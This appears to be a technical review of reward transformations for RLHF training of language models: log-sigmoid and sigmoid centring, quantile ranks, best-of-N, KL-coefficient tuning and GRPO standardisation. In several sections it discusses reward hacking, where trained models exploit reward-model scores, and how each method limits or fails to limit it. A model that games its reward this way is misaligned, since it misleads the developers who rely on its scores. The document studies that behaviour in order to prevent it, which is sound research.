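When 1/β is a whole number, it is the number of independent comparisons with the reference that a response must win in a row to pass. The lowest coefficient in the helpfulness runs of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues was about 0.02, which corresponds to 49 wins in a row. A response with a 99% chance of winning each comparison has a 61% chance of winning them all, while one with a 99.9% chance per comparison has a 95% chance, so the ratio between the two responses' chances grows from 1.01 to 1.56. This is still tiny compared with the factor of more than 100 billion that the raw reward gives at the lowest coefficient they used for it, about 0.09.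 But how flat the top of the curve is in practice depends on β as well as on the reference.

Preference as Reward (PAR) uses the probability σ(r − r_ref) instead of its logarithm. The average of this probability over prompts and responses is the reward model's estimate of how often the trained model beats the reference, so training on PAR maximises a predicted win rate. Raising the probability from 10% to 20% on one prompt increases the reward by as much as raising it from 80% to 90% on another. Under LSC, the first change increases the reward by 0.69 and the second by 0.12.

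### How far the premises hold

The derivation relies on the Bradley–Terry model to turn a score difference into a probability. That model gives each response a single score, so it can't represent cyclic preferences. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study generative reward models, which write out a comparison of two responses instead of scoring each one. They note that such models can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If each response in this cycle beats the next one 70% of the time, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

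Disagreement between annotators is harder to notice. Fang and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model can represent split votes only by shrinking the gap between scores. A response that every annotator finds slightly better and one that 60% love and 40% hate can both score 0.4 above the reference, in which case LSC and PAR treat them identically.

The probabilities are also least reliable where they are highest. Fu and colleagues compared σ(r − r_ref) with win rates judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together at first, but the relationship weakened above a predicted probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points. Their reward model ordered about 70% of held-out pairs correctly, so a predicted 99.9% should not be read as one loss in a thousand. This is a bigger problem for raw-reward training, which gives full credit for the step from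 99% to 99.9%, than for the transformations, which give almost none.

The other premise, that a good response is one that beats the reference, is a choice of definition, and it can go wrong even with a perfect reward model. If the starting model makes the same factual error in every answer to a prompt, a response that repeats the error in better prose will probably beat the reference and count as good. If the starting model is already excellent, an acceptable answer may score below the reference. So "good" means good relative to the starting model's answers to that prompt. A team that needs an absolute standard, such as "contains no dangerous instructions", would do better with pass-or-fail labels and the version of the derivation that has no reference.

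### Estimating the reference score

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues advise choosing a reference score that represents a good response, that the model can plausibly reach, and at which the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference response. A refusal is harmless enough by definition, and scoring it takes one call to the reward model per prompt.

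A refusal is useless as a standard of helpfulness, so for that task they estimated the 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores:

1. Draw 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and score them.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt.
3. Train one model to predict the mean from the prompt and another to predict the standard deviation.
4. Assume that the scores follow a bell curve and set r_ref to the predicted mean plus 1.04 predicted standard deviations.

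With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, r_ref is about 3.1. The two prediction models can be used to set a reference for a new prompt without sampling. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a way to estimate the mean with less compute. It adds a second output, called a value head, to a frozen reward model and trains this head to predict, from the prompt alone, the average score of K sampled responses. The paper uses this prediction to improve the reward model, but the prediction could also serve as a reference score if the samples come from the starting model. The method does not provide the standard deviation needed to calculate a percentile.

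The bell-curve assumption can fail badly when the starting model sometimes refuses. Suppose 80% of its responses score 2 and the other 20% are refusals that score −6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 3.2, so the formula gives an 85th percentile of 3.7, even though no response scores above 2. With 64 scores for a prompt, one can easily compare the fitted value with the tenth-highest score, which is close to the actual 85th percentile.

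Fu and colleagues don't estimate a percentile. They draw M responses from the starting model, ten by default, and average the resulting probabilities:

reward = (1/M) · Σ σ(r − r_ref,m)

Averaging the sigmoids, rather than taking the sigmoid of the average score, flattens the curve when the references differ widely. With one reference at −2 and another at 2, the slope at 0 is 0.10 instead of 0.25, and the reward saturates later.

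Varying M, the number of references per prompt, from one to ten barely changed the training curves, so one was enough. This is probably because, under the formula, a single randomly drawn reference gives the same reward on average as ten, only with more noise, and the sigmoid is bounded, so an unlucky draw can shift the reward by at most 1. The number of samples matters more when the reference is a percentile. If the scores follow a bell curve, an 85th percentile fitted to ten of them has a standard error of about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for 64.

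### References that are too low or too high

To see the effect of a misplaced reference, consider four answers to one prompt: a bad one (−2), an ordinary one (0), a good one (2) and a suspicious one that exploits the reward model (8). The table gives the gain in transformed reward from each answer to the next for three references: 0 (sensible), −6 (too low) and 10 (too high).

| Transformation | Reference | Bad to ordinary | Ordinary to good | Good to suspicious |
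|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | any | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Log-sigmoid | −6 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| Log-sigmoid | 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.87 |
| Sigmoid | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Sigmoid | −6 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| Sigmoid | 10 | 0.00004 | 0.0003 | 0.12 |

With the low reference, both functions are saturated before training begins. Even a bad answer beats the reference 98% of the time, so there is little left to gain. A smaller β could restore the signal's strength on this prompt, but it would also apply to prompts with sensible references, where training would push much too hard.

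With the high reference, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line over all four answers, so training behaves like raw-reward training and fully rewards the exploit. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues say the transformation has no effect in this case.

The sigmoid fails differently and, to my reading of the numbers, more dangerously.

It gives almost no reward for improving an ordinary answer to a good one, and about 400 times as much for moving from the good answer to the exploit.

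Fu and colleagues tried the right-shifted curve σ(3(z − 3)), where z is the centred reward. This is a steeper sigmoid with the reference set 3 points too high. Training with it started slowly and later led to reward hacking. About 90% of the curve's rise lies between z = 2 and z = 4, where the predicted probability of beating the original reference goes from 88% to 98%. Their reward model's probabilities had already become unreliable at 80%.

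The best reference therefore depends on the function. Suppose a prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the reference is at the 85th percentile. An average response from the starting model then has z = −2.1, where the log-sigmoid's slope is 0.89 but the sigmoid's is 0.10, well below its maximum of 0.25. The sigmoid works better with an average response as its reference.

Fu and colleagues report that PAR limited reward hacking and that LSC did not prevent it. But they ran LSC with the 85th percentile as the reference and PAR with ordinary responses, so both the reference and the function differed. Above a shared reference, the two curves almost coincide. LSC's higher reference, which delays saturation, could explain part of the difference. LSC also gives bad answers very negative rewards, which make the critic's task harder and could also contribute to the difference.

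### Testing the centre and the curve separately

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested each half of LSC separately on the helpfulness task. Centring alone changed nothing, and the log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw reward. Fu and colleagues, using a model of 2 billion parameters, also found that the sigmoid and tanh achieved higher win rates when centred, and that even a single reference was much better than none.

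These results show that zero is a poor reference, but they do not show that per-prompt offsets are the reason. The reward model's scores might have been too high or too low on every prompt, in which case subtracting one well-chosen constant, which neither ablation included, would have been enough. A developer can get a rough answer by scoring a few responses to each of several hundred prompts and measuring how much the average score varies between prompts. If those averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, half the prompts have an average more than 2 points from the overall mean, so no single constant will work well for every prompt.

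One paper does report gains from centring alone. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew k responses per prompt from the starting model before training and subtracted their mean score from the raw reward, without applying a nonlinear function. The 7-billion-parameter models trained this way beat ordinary PPO in both human and automated evaluations. The subtraction cannot change the ideal solution, so the gain must have another source, possibly less noisy updates. Shen and colleagues list variance reduction among the benefits.

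Another possible explanation is the rescaling, which multiplies the centred reward by λ, the running mean of the raw reward divided by the running mean of the centred reward. If these means are 3 and 0.5, λ is 6, which has the same effect on the ideal solution as dividing β by 6. Early in training the centred mean is close to zero, so λ can be very large. Adding a constant to every raw score also changes λ, so the arbitrary level of the reward still affects training through the scaling. Because checkpoints were chosen by validation reward and not at matched KL divergence, the results do not separate the effects of centring and scaling.

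Using more baseline responses seemed to help in their experiments. On helpfulness, the win rate minus the loss rate against PPO was 3 percentage points with one response, 15 with three and 18.5 with five, though 100 prompts are too few to distinguish three responses from five. A single response may work less well here than in PAR because, without a sigmoid, an unusual baseline shifts the reward by the full size of its error.

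### Fixed and moving references

A reference score from the starting model stays fixed as the trained model improves, so the reward gradually saturates. If developers instead took the reference from the current model, it would rise with the response scores. Typical responses would stay near z = 0, where the sigmoid is steepest, and the sigmoid would no longer limit how high scores can rise.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues give a related argument for fixed references, which they call anchors. Their method uses a generative reward model to compare each response with the anchors, and rewards the response for each anchor it beats. Dividing this count by the number of anchors gives PAR with a yes-or-no verdict in place of each probability. The result directly estimates the chance of beating the starting model, without the Bradley–Terry model. Cycles among the sampled responses do not arise because the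 method never compares those responses with each other. Using the logarithm of this estimate would require handling responses that beat no anchors, since log 0 is minus infinity.

The paper also tests a version that compares the current model's responses with one another instead of with fixed anchors. It credits fixed anchors with more stable training, but the measured differences were small. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, with models that reason before answering and without repeated votes, fixed anchors scored 0.7 points higher with the larger reward model and 0.6 points lower with the smaller one. Eight to sixteen anchors gave most of the benefit, and performance levelled off or fell slightly at 256, perhaps because so many anchors from one model largely repeat each other.

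## Using ranks instead of scores

A developer who distrusts the reward model's scale can discard it and keep only the order of the responses. The quantile of a response with raw reward r is

u = F(r) = the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score lower

A response that outscores 90% of the responses sampled for the same prompt has a rank of u = 0.9, whether it leads them by 0.1 points or by 10. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) calls the conversion from scores to ranks calibration and proves that no strictly increasing change to the scores alters u. An unknown offset added to every score on a prompt therefore has no effect, and the developer needs no reference score.

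The quantile is also the chance that a response outscores a random one from the starting model, so it amounts to Preference as Reward (PAR) with each probability replaced by 1 or 0. The two differ most when scores are close. A response that scores 0.1 higher than every reference gets about 0.52 under PAR and 1 under the quantile.

### Estimating the quantile

The estimate takes three steps:

1. Before training, draw n responses to each prompt from the starting model and score them.
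2. For each response that training uses, count how many of the n score lower.
3. Divide the count by n.

The standard error is √(u(1 − u)/n). With 100 samples per prompt, the number Balashankar and colleagues used, it is 0.05 for a median response and 0.01 for a response at u = 0.01, which is as large as the quantile itself.

With 50 samples, the estimate moves in steps of 2%, so it can't resolve smaller differences. A response with a true quantile of 0.001 has a 95% chance of outscoring none of the 50, and one with a true quantile of 0.02 has a 36% chance. If neither outscores any sample, both get an estimate of 0, even though one may be dangerous and the other only clumsy. The same limit applies at the top, where an exploit that outscores all 50 samples gets the same reward as an excellent answer that does so.

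How ties are counted matters when the reward takes few values, as when a grader only passes or fails answers. Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win, so a passing answer scores 0.5 higher than a failing one on every prompt. If ties count as full wins, the gap equals the share of the starting model's answers that pass, so it is only 0.05 on a hard prompt with a 5% pass rate.

### Training on the quantile

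For continuous scores, the starting model's quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, since by definition a tenth of its responses lie below 0.1, and so on. The normalising constant in the ideal solution π* is then the same for every prompt and every reward model:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, built a training algorithm, QRPO, on this formula. The ideal solution satisfies

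β log(π*/π0) = u − β log Z

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods avoid computing Z by comparing two responses, so that Z cancels. Once Z is known, a single response is enough. QRPO minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, with the model being trained in place of π*. This would not work with the raw reward, because Z would then depend mostly on rare high scores. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate of Z would take about e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴⁰) samples per prompt.

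The right-hand side also gives the value of u above which a response gains probability, which is β log Z. At β = 0.1 this is 0.77, so the ideal solution raises the probability of only the top 23% of the starting model's responses. At β = 0.01 it does so for only the top 5%.

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs: DPO, its length-normalised variant SimPO, and REBEL, which fits the difference between two raw rewards. They trained 225 models per method, starting from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion. The table gives some of their results for Llama.

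| Method | Chat win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | LeetCode tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| DPO | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| SimPO | 47.0% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 39.5% | 26.1% |
| QRPO | 49.8% | 32.7% |

The chat column shows results on the UltraFeedback dataset. On a second chat dataset, QRPO led SimPO by 1.4 points. With Mistral, QRPO matched the best baseline or was within half a point of it.

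REBEL is the closest to a raw-reward baseline, but it also differs from QRPO in using pairs. The team selected each method's best run on validation data, not at matched KL divergence. The winning chat runs used very coarse quantiles, with three reference responses per prompt on UltraFeedback and one on the other dataset, where the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1. These results therefore support using a noisy win-or-lose signal more than using fine ranking. More references did help when QRPO trained on the starting model's own responses, but they made little difference when the training responses came from a stronger model, since most of those already ranked near the top.

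### Best-of-N as a reward transformation

Now let the reward be log u. The weight exp(log u/β) is u^(1/β), whose average over the starting model's responses is Z = β/(β + 1). Dividing the weight by Z gives

π*(y|x)/π0(y|x) = (1 + 1/β) · u^(1/β)

With β = 1/(N − 1), the right-hand side becomes N·u^(N−1). This is exactly the best-of-N distribution, because any of the N draws can be the highest-scoring one, and the other N − 1 must all score lower. As with the log-sigmoid, 1/β is the number of comparisons a response must win, but here each comparison is with a fresh draw from the starting model.

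The KL divergence is the average of log N + (N − 1) log u under this distribution. Since the average of log u is −1/N, the divergence for continuous scores is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For best-of-4 this gives a divergence of 0.64. The next table compares best-of-4 with the plain quantile and the raw reward at the same divergence. The raw-reward row assumes normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. The win rate is the chance of outscoring a random response from the starting model.

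| Reward | β | Worst 1% | Worst tenth | Best tenth | Best 1% | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1% | 50% |
| Raw reward | 0.89 | 0.028% | 0.80% | 44% | 11.5% | 78.7% |
| Quantile, u | 0.20 | 0.037% | 0.47% | 39% | 4.8% | 80.4% |
| Log quantile, log u (best-of-4) | 0.33 | 0.000001% | 0.01% | 34% | 3.9% | 80.0% |

Best-of-4 returns a response from the starting model's worst tenth only if all four draws come from there, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. For the plain quantile, the probability is

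(exp(0.1/β) − 1)/(exp(1/β) − 1)

With β = 0.2034, which gives the same divergence, this is 0.64/135.6, or 0.47%. So the logarithm makes these responses 47 times rarer and lowers the win rate by 0.4 points.

The quantile u has a slope of 1 everywhere, so a fall from the 10th percentile to the 1st lowers the reward by 0.09, the same as a fall from the 99th to the 90th. Its logarithm has a slope of 1/u, so the first fall lowers the reward by 2.3 and the second by about 0.1. At the coefficients in the table, training on log u multiplies the odds of a median response against one at the 1st percentile by 125,000, while training on u multiplies them by 11. The plain quantile is also bounded, so at this β training on it can't reduce any response's probability by more than a factor of 28.

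In the bell-curve case, best-of-4 raises the average score by 1.03 standard deviations. The raw reward raises it by 1.13, the most any model could achieve at this divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found that best-of-N comes close to the limit in practice.

Best-of-N also behaves much like the log-sigmoid. In the earlier example with five outputs, best-of-2 gives the terrible output a probability of 0.01%, the bad one 4.0% and the suspicious one 4.0%, at a divergence of 0.16. The log-sigmoid gave them 0.005%, 4.2% and 3.7%, at a divergence of 0.15. Both have β = 1 and multiply each output's starting probability by its chance of winning one comparison.

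Matrenok and colleagues show that the choice between u and log u matters less as β falls. Almost all the probability is then near u = 1, where log u is close to u − 1, so the plain quantile u approximates best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1. The approximation fails in the low tail. At β = 0.1, the probability of an output from the worst tenth is about 1 in 13,000 with the plain quantile and 1 in 100 billion with best-of-11.

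In their preliminary experiments, log u performed slightly worse than u. They suggest that the two lead to different optimisation dynamics, and average performance would be a poor measure of rare failures anyway. The logarithm also needs a floor for responses that outscore none of the samples. One option is (count + 1)/(n + 1), which puts the lowest reward at −3.9 with 50 samples.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

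Generating N responses to every query takes N times as much compute as generating one. Two papers from July 2024 avoid this by fine-tuning a model to sample from the best-of-N distribution in a single draw. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, tested this on controlled generation and summarisation. Best-of-N itself performed best, and their model came closest to it, ahead of models trained on the standard KL-regularised objective.

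*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to Google's Gemma models and reports better results than other RLHF algorithms on several benchmarks. Training on log u minimises KL(π‖π*), which mainly penalises the model for giving responses that best-of-N almost never gives. BOND adds KL(π*‖π), which penalises the model for missing responses that best-of-N gives.

BOND also uses a moving anchor, meaning that the model it samples from is updated during training. These small steps compound quickly. If a model matches best-of-4 sampling from the original, applying best-of-4 to that model is the same as applying best-of-16 to the original. Matrenok and colleagues recommend a similar update for the quantile reward, which saturates once a trained model outscores nearly everything the starting model produces.

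### Matching the transformation to deployment

If users see one sampled response, the plain quantile gives the highest win rate at a given divergence, and the logarithm comes close. Balashankar and colleagues studied deployed systems that draw several responses. They proved that a suitable reward exists for any sampling procedure, and they searched for good functions of u in two cases.

When the system returns the best of N responses, one good response is enough, so training can concentrate on the top of the ranking. For N = 4, exp(10u) was nearly optimal, where u is the response's quantile. The top tenth of the ranking accounts for 63% of this function's range. When an attacker samples N times and keeps the most harmful response, every response has to be acceptable. For N = 4, −exp(−10u) was nearly optimal in this case, and the bottom tenth accounts for 63% of its range. The logarithm also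 did better than the plain quantile in this case, but not as well as the exponential.

The search did not require a language model because, for continuous scores, the win rate and the divergence depend only on β, the function and the sampling procedure. A developer can therefore compute both by numerical integration and compare functions before training anything.

The team then trained small PaLM 2 models with PPO at several values of β. A larger PaLM 2 reward model, which agreed with human labels about 77% of the time, judged the responses. They report these gains over the best existing method:

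- up to 3% in best-of-4 win rate on helpfulness
- up to 8% in best-of-4 win rate on summarisation
- up to 5% in worst-of-4 win rate on harmlessness

Without special sampling, the plain quantile gave better win rates at a given KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched the best methods on summarisation. These experiments are better evidence for using ranks than the QRPO comparison is, because they measured win rate across a range of KL divergences.

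In another test, the team added a fixed phrase to the preferred answers in the reward model's training data, then moved it to the rejected answers in the test data. Calibrated reward models kept more of their accuracy than uncalibrated ones. Calibration alone can't explain this, because converting scores to exact quantiles preserves the order of two answers to the same prompt. The gain must come from how the team fitted or estimated the calibrated scores.

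### What the ranking discards

The main objection to ranks is that they discard how bad an output is. The starting model's worst 1% of outputs may be a little stiff on one prompt and recommend a lethal dose on another. Both get u ≤ 0.01, so training discourages both equally.

One defense of ranks is that raw scores don't measure harm either. Matrenok and colleagues accept that the shape of the quantile's distribution may not suit every task, and suggest applying a further function to the quantile u, such as one that restores a bell curve. But the same function applies to every prompt, so it can't recover the difference between a prompt where the score gap was large and one where it was tiny.

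Discarding the size of score differences does the most harm on prompts where the starting model usually fails. Suppose 90% of its responses are bad, with a score of −6, and 10% are good, with a score of 2. Best-of-4, which uses only ranks, returns a bad response 66% of the time, because all four draws are often bad. The ideal solution to raw-reward training with β = 2 would reduce that to 14% by moving much further from the starting model on this prompt. Rank-based training moves the model as far on this prompt as on one where every answer is fine and the order is mostly noise.

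Ranks also rely on the reward model's ordering of the top responses, where it is least trustworthy. If an exploit outscores every honest answer, best-of-N returns it whenever it is drawn. But best-of-N can make a response at most N times as common as it was, so an exploit that starts at 0.1% stays below 0.4% under best-of-4, however high its score. This limit loosens as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used a reward model to choose among answers to school mathematics problems, and accuracy peaked at 79.3% before falling to 71.5% at N = 512. An N of 512 corresponds to training on log u with β of about 0.002.

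## Applying the transformation in training

The training loop should transform the reward model's score before applying the KL penalty. The pseudocode below, for PPO and similar algorithms, follows the order that Fu and colleagues use for Preference as Reward (PAR), but computes the reference scores in advance.

```
before training, for each prompt x:
    sample responses from π0, score them, store r_ref(x)

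for each batch of prompts:
    sample     y from the current model π
    score      r = reward_model(x, y)
    centre     z = r − r_ref(x)
    transform  s = f(z)
    penalise   reward at token t = −β · log(π(y_t)/π0(y_t)),
               plus s at the last token
    compute    advantages from these rewards
    update     π, and the critic if there is one
```

An advantage is the weight that the policy gradient gives to a response or a token. It measures how much better the response or token did than expected.

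### Steps in the wrong order

Applying the sigmoid before centring gives σ(r) − σ(r_ref). The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the ideal solution is the same as with an uncentred sigmoid, σ(r). When all the responses to a prompt have high scores, this gives them nearly the same reward.

Subtracting the KL penalty before transforming the reward gives f(z − β log(π/π0)), so the penalty saturates along with the reward. Suppose a response has drifted far enough from the starting model to incur a 3-point penalty. At z = 8, the sigmoid reduces that penalty to 0.006, so it almost disappears for the responses most likely to be exploits.

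The sigmoid can weaken a length penalty in the same way. Fu and colleagues subtract theirs from the raw reward before the transformation, so an overlong response with a very high score loses almost nothing. Subtracting the penalty afterwards would keep its full force but require a much smaller coefficient, because a 3-point penalty is three times the sigmoid's whole range.

Standardising the scores before applying the sigmoid is a subtler mistake. If the code subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation, most inputs lie between −2 and 2 however far the scores have risen. The sigmoid then never saturates for typical responses, and the reference point shifts as the model changes.

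### Retuning the KL coefficient

The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so a small gain in raw reward raises the transformed reward by at most a quarter as much. If β stays the same, the KL penalty becomes at least four times as strong relative to reward gains. The factor is 9.5 at z = 2 and 57 at z = 4. For the log-sigmoid, the factor is 2 at the reference (z = 0) and close to 1 far below it.

No single correction to the KL coefficient β works for a whole sweep. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues chose their coefficients so that raw and transformed runs would reach similar KL divergences. On helpfulness, β ran from about 0.29 down to 0.09 for the raw reward and from 0.14 down to 0.02 for the log-sigmoid. The transformed coefficient was about half the raw one at the lowest divergence and less than a quarter of it at the highest, where more responses had reached the flat part of the curve. A developer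 switching to a sigmoid could start with short runs at β/4, β/10 and β/40, record each run's KL divergence, and compare it with a raw-reward run at the same divergence.

Fu and colleagues list only one penalty coefficient, 0.005, and plot their results against the number of training examples instead of the divergence. With PAR, this coefficient restrains the model at least as strongly as 0.02 does with the raw reward, and at z = 4 as strongly as 0.28 does. In a separate test, they raised the coefficient for the raw reward from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowered the reward model's score and improved the win rate. Some of PAR's advantage over the raw reward may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty, which a developer could get without any transformation.

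Two common ways of rescaling rewards also change the effective penalty:

- Running standardisation uses (r − μ)/s, where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of all rewards so far.
- Min-max scaling uses (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min), with the running minimum and maximum.

At any given moment, standardisation and min-max scaling are both linear functions of the raw reward, so they have the same optimal policy as the raw reward with a KL coefficient of β·s for standardisation, where s is the standard deviation of the scores, or β·(r_max − r_min) for min-max scaling. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3 and have ranged from −10 to 15, a nominal β of 0.005 acts like 0.015 under standardisation and 0.125 under min-max scaling. The larger effective coefficient could explain why min-max scaling reduced reward hacking in the experiments of Fu and colleagues and standardisation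 did not. The min-max range never shrinks, so a single outlier weakens the reward signal for the rest of the run. Neither method removes the offset between prompts, because both use the same statistics for every prompt.

### Algorithms with a critic

PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler related method, rely on a critic. The advantage of a token depends on how far the rewards that follow it exceed the critic's prediction. The critic is trained to minimise its squared error, so errors ten times as large produce a loss a hundred times as large. If raw rewards climb quickly, the critic's predictions can lag behind them.

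PAR reduces this risk by capping the variance of the critic's target at 1/4, a far tighter limit than Fu and colleagues' variance theorem gives. This limit doesn't account for the KL penalty, but the penalty is small at their settings, where a response whose log-ratios sum to 40 loses 0.2 from its reward.

In the PAR experiments, the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, so its first predictions are already on the right scale for training on raw rewards. PAR rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a critic that starts by predicting 5 has to learn the new scale. Training the critic alone briefly before the first policy update would probably help.

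As a side effect, discounting favours short responses when the reward is positive and long ones when it is negative. Fu and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.999, so a final reward keeps 90% of its value at the start of a 100-token response but only 37% at the start of a 1,000-token one. At z = 0, the discounted sigmoid reward is therefore 0.45 for the short response and 0.18 for the long one. The log-sigmoid is always negative, and its discounted values are −0.63 and −0.25, so the long response scores higher. Setting γ to 1 removes this effect. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, responses from their log-sigmoid run were 29% longer than those from their PAR run, but discounting may not be the cause, because reward hacking also tends to lengthen answers.

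### Group standardisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to a prompt and computes

advantage = (s − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

where s is the transformed reward. The division removes the scale of the transformation but keeps its shape within the group. The next table applies it to two invented groups of four responses, one with a wide spread of scores and one in which every response is far above the reference.

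| Centred rewards | Transformation | Standard deviation of s | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, −2, 0, 2 | raw reward | 2.96 | −1.52, −0.17, 0.51, 1.18 |
| −6, −2, 0, 2 | sigmoid | 0.34 | −1.08, −0.74, 0.36, 1.47 |
| −6, −2, 0, 2 | log-sigmoid | 2.29 | −1.64, 0.05, 0.67, 0.92 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | raw reward | 1.12 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | sigmoid or log-sigmoid | 0.0009 | −1.65, 0.05, 0.68, 0.91 |

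In the first group, the choice of transformation still matters, because the log-sigmoid separates the terrible response clearly from the merely bad one, while the sigmoid scores them much the same. In the second group, both transformations are almost flat, so training would change little without standardisation. Dividing by 0.0009 restores advantages of ordinary size, and the response at 9 gains probability almost as fast as under the raw reward. Group standardisation therefore cancels most of the protection that saturation is meant to give against high-scoring exploits.

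Standardising the reward also changes the role of β. Fu and colleagues put GRPO's KL penalty in the loss, outside the standardisation. Dividing the reward but not the penalty by the reward's standard deviation has the same local effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. As a prompt saturates, its effective KL coefficient falls towards zero, and the rule of starting from a quarter of the old β no longer applies.

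Several papers report harm from this division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. When responses are about equally good, the division magnifies the noise until it looks like a real difference in quality. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, removing the division improved win rates and diversity. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation, where the division turned near-identical scores into large advantages and led to reward hacking.

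*AlphaBet* (2026) provides the closest test of a carefully shaped reward. It trained a model to predict events using Brier and log scores, which on average reward a forecaster most for reporting its true probabilities. Group standardisation made the forecasts too extreme and worsened both scores, because dividing by the group's standard deviation changed which forecasts the reward favoured. The model still picked the right outcome about as often.

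A bounded reward does not guarantee small advantages either. If one response in a group of n gets 1 and the rest get 0, its advantage is √(n − 1), which is 2 for five responses and about 14 for 200. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction when agents were trained with a reward term limited to between 0 and 1. Its training code pooled up to 200 separate steps in each group.

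For a curved transformation of a reward-model score, the safer default is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the group standard deviation. The learning rate and β then need retuning, because the advantages become smaller and shrink further as prompts saturate.

### Two-valued rewards

If the grader returns only 0 or 1, the shape of f has no effect. The transformed reward is f(0) + (f(1) − f(0))·r, which is linear in r, so applying any increasing transformation is equivalent to dividing β by f(1) − f(0). Group standardisation cancels this rescaling too.

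*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when each group has only two responses, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. A lead of 0.001 then counts as much as a lead of 10. A developer who runs GRPO with pairs and group standardisation is therefore training on wins and losses, whatever transformation the code applies to the reward.

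### PAR under different algorithms

Fu and colleagues trained four models with PPO, A2C and GRPO, comparing the raw reward with PAR. Under PPO, PAR helped three of the four models. The table summarises the results for the other two algorithms. Win rates are against the starting model, as judged by GPT-5-nano.

| Model | A2C, raw reward | A2C, PAR | GRPO, raw reward | GRPO, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
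| Gemma2-2B | collapsed to 0.40 | about 0.74 | stable | stable |
| Gemma2-9B | fell from about 0.5 to 0 | stable, modest gain | mild late decline | mild late decline |
| Llama3.1-8B | stable | stable | fell from 0.68 to 0.52 | ended near 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | stable, little gain | stable, little gain | 0.84 | 0.81 |

PAR prevented both collapses under A2C. Under GRPO it made a visible difference only on Llama, where it slowed the decline without stopping it. The test set had 256 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate near 0.8 is about 0.025. The raw reward's small lead on Qwen could therefore be chance.

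Fu and colleagues take the small effect under GRPO as support for their view that PAR works largely by keeping the critic stable. Group standardisation could also explain the small effect, because it already controls the scale of the raw reward and prevents PAR from saturating. Under either explanation, the two rewards should give similar results with GRPO. The Llama run shows that reward hacking can occur without a critic, and PAR gave only weak protection there, as expected if standardisation were undoing the saturation. Running GRPO with PAR but without dividing by the group standard deviation would help to separate the two explanations.

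DPO learns from fixed pairs of responses, so it has no explicit reward to transform. Fu and colleagues included it for comparison. DPO reached a win rate of about 0.74 on Llama, well above both GRPO runs, and did better than GRPO and A2C on Gemma2-9B. For a team that already has good preference pairs, DPO is worth trying before tuning a transformation.

### Groups in which every response scores the same

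When every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This happens more often as models improve. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the extreme case by training only on mathematics problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks for two Qwen3 models.

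| Training method | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| GRPO with three artificial zeros per group | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| GRPO with a reward-model score added | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| GRPO with deliberately wrong solutions | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Adding zeros to the list of rewards makes the advantages of the correct answers positive again, but also makes them all equal. This helped the smaller model, but on the larger model, every number of zeros that Yang and colleagues tried did worse than ordinary GRPO.

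The best method prompted the model to write incorrect solutions and used them for two of the eight responses. When the researchers instead replaced the final answer of a correct solution with a wrong one, the larger model's average fell to 33.4, even though the rewards in the group varied just as much. This suggests that, when a transformation is saturated, finding worse responses is more useful than magnifying tiny score differences.

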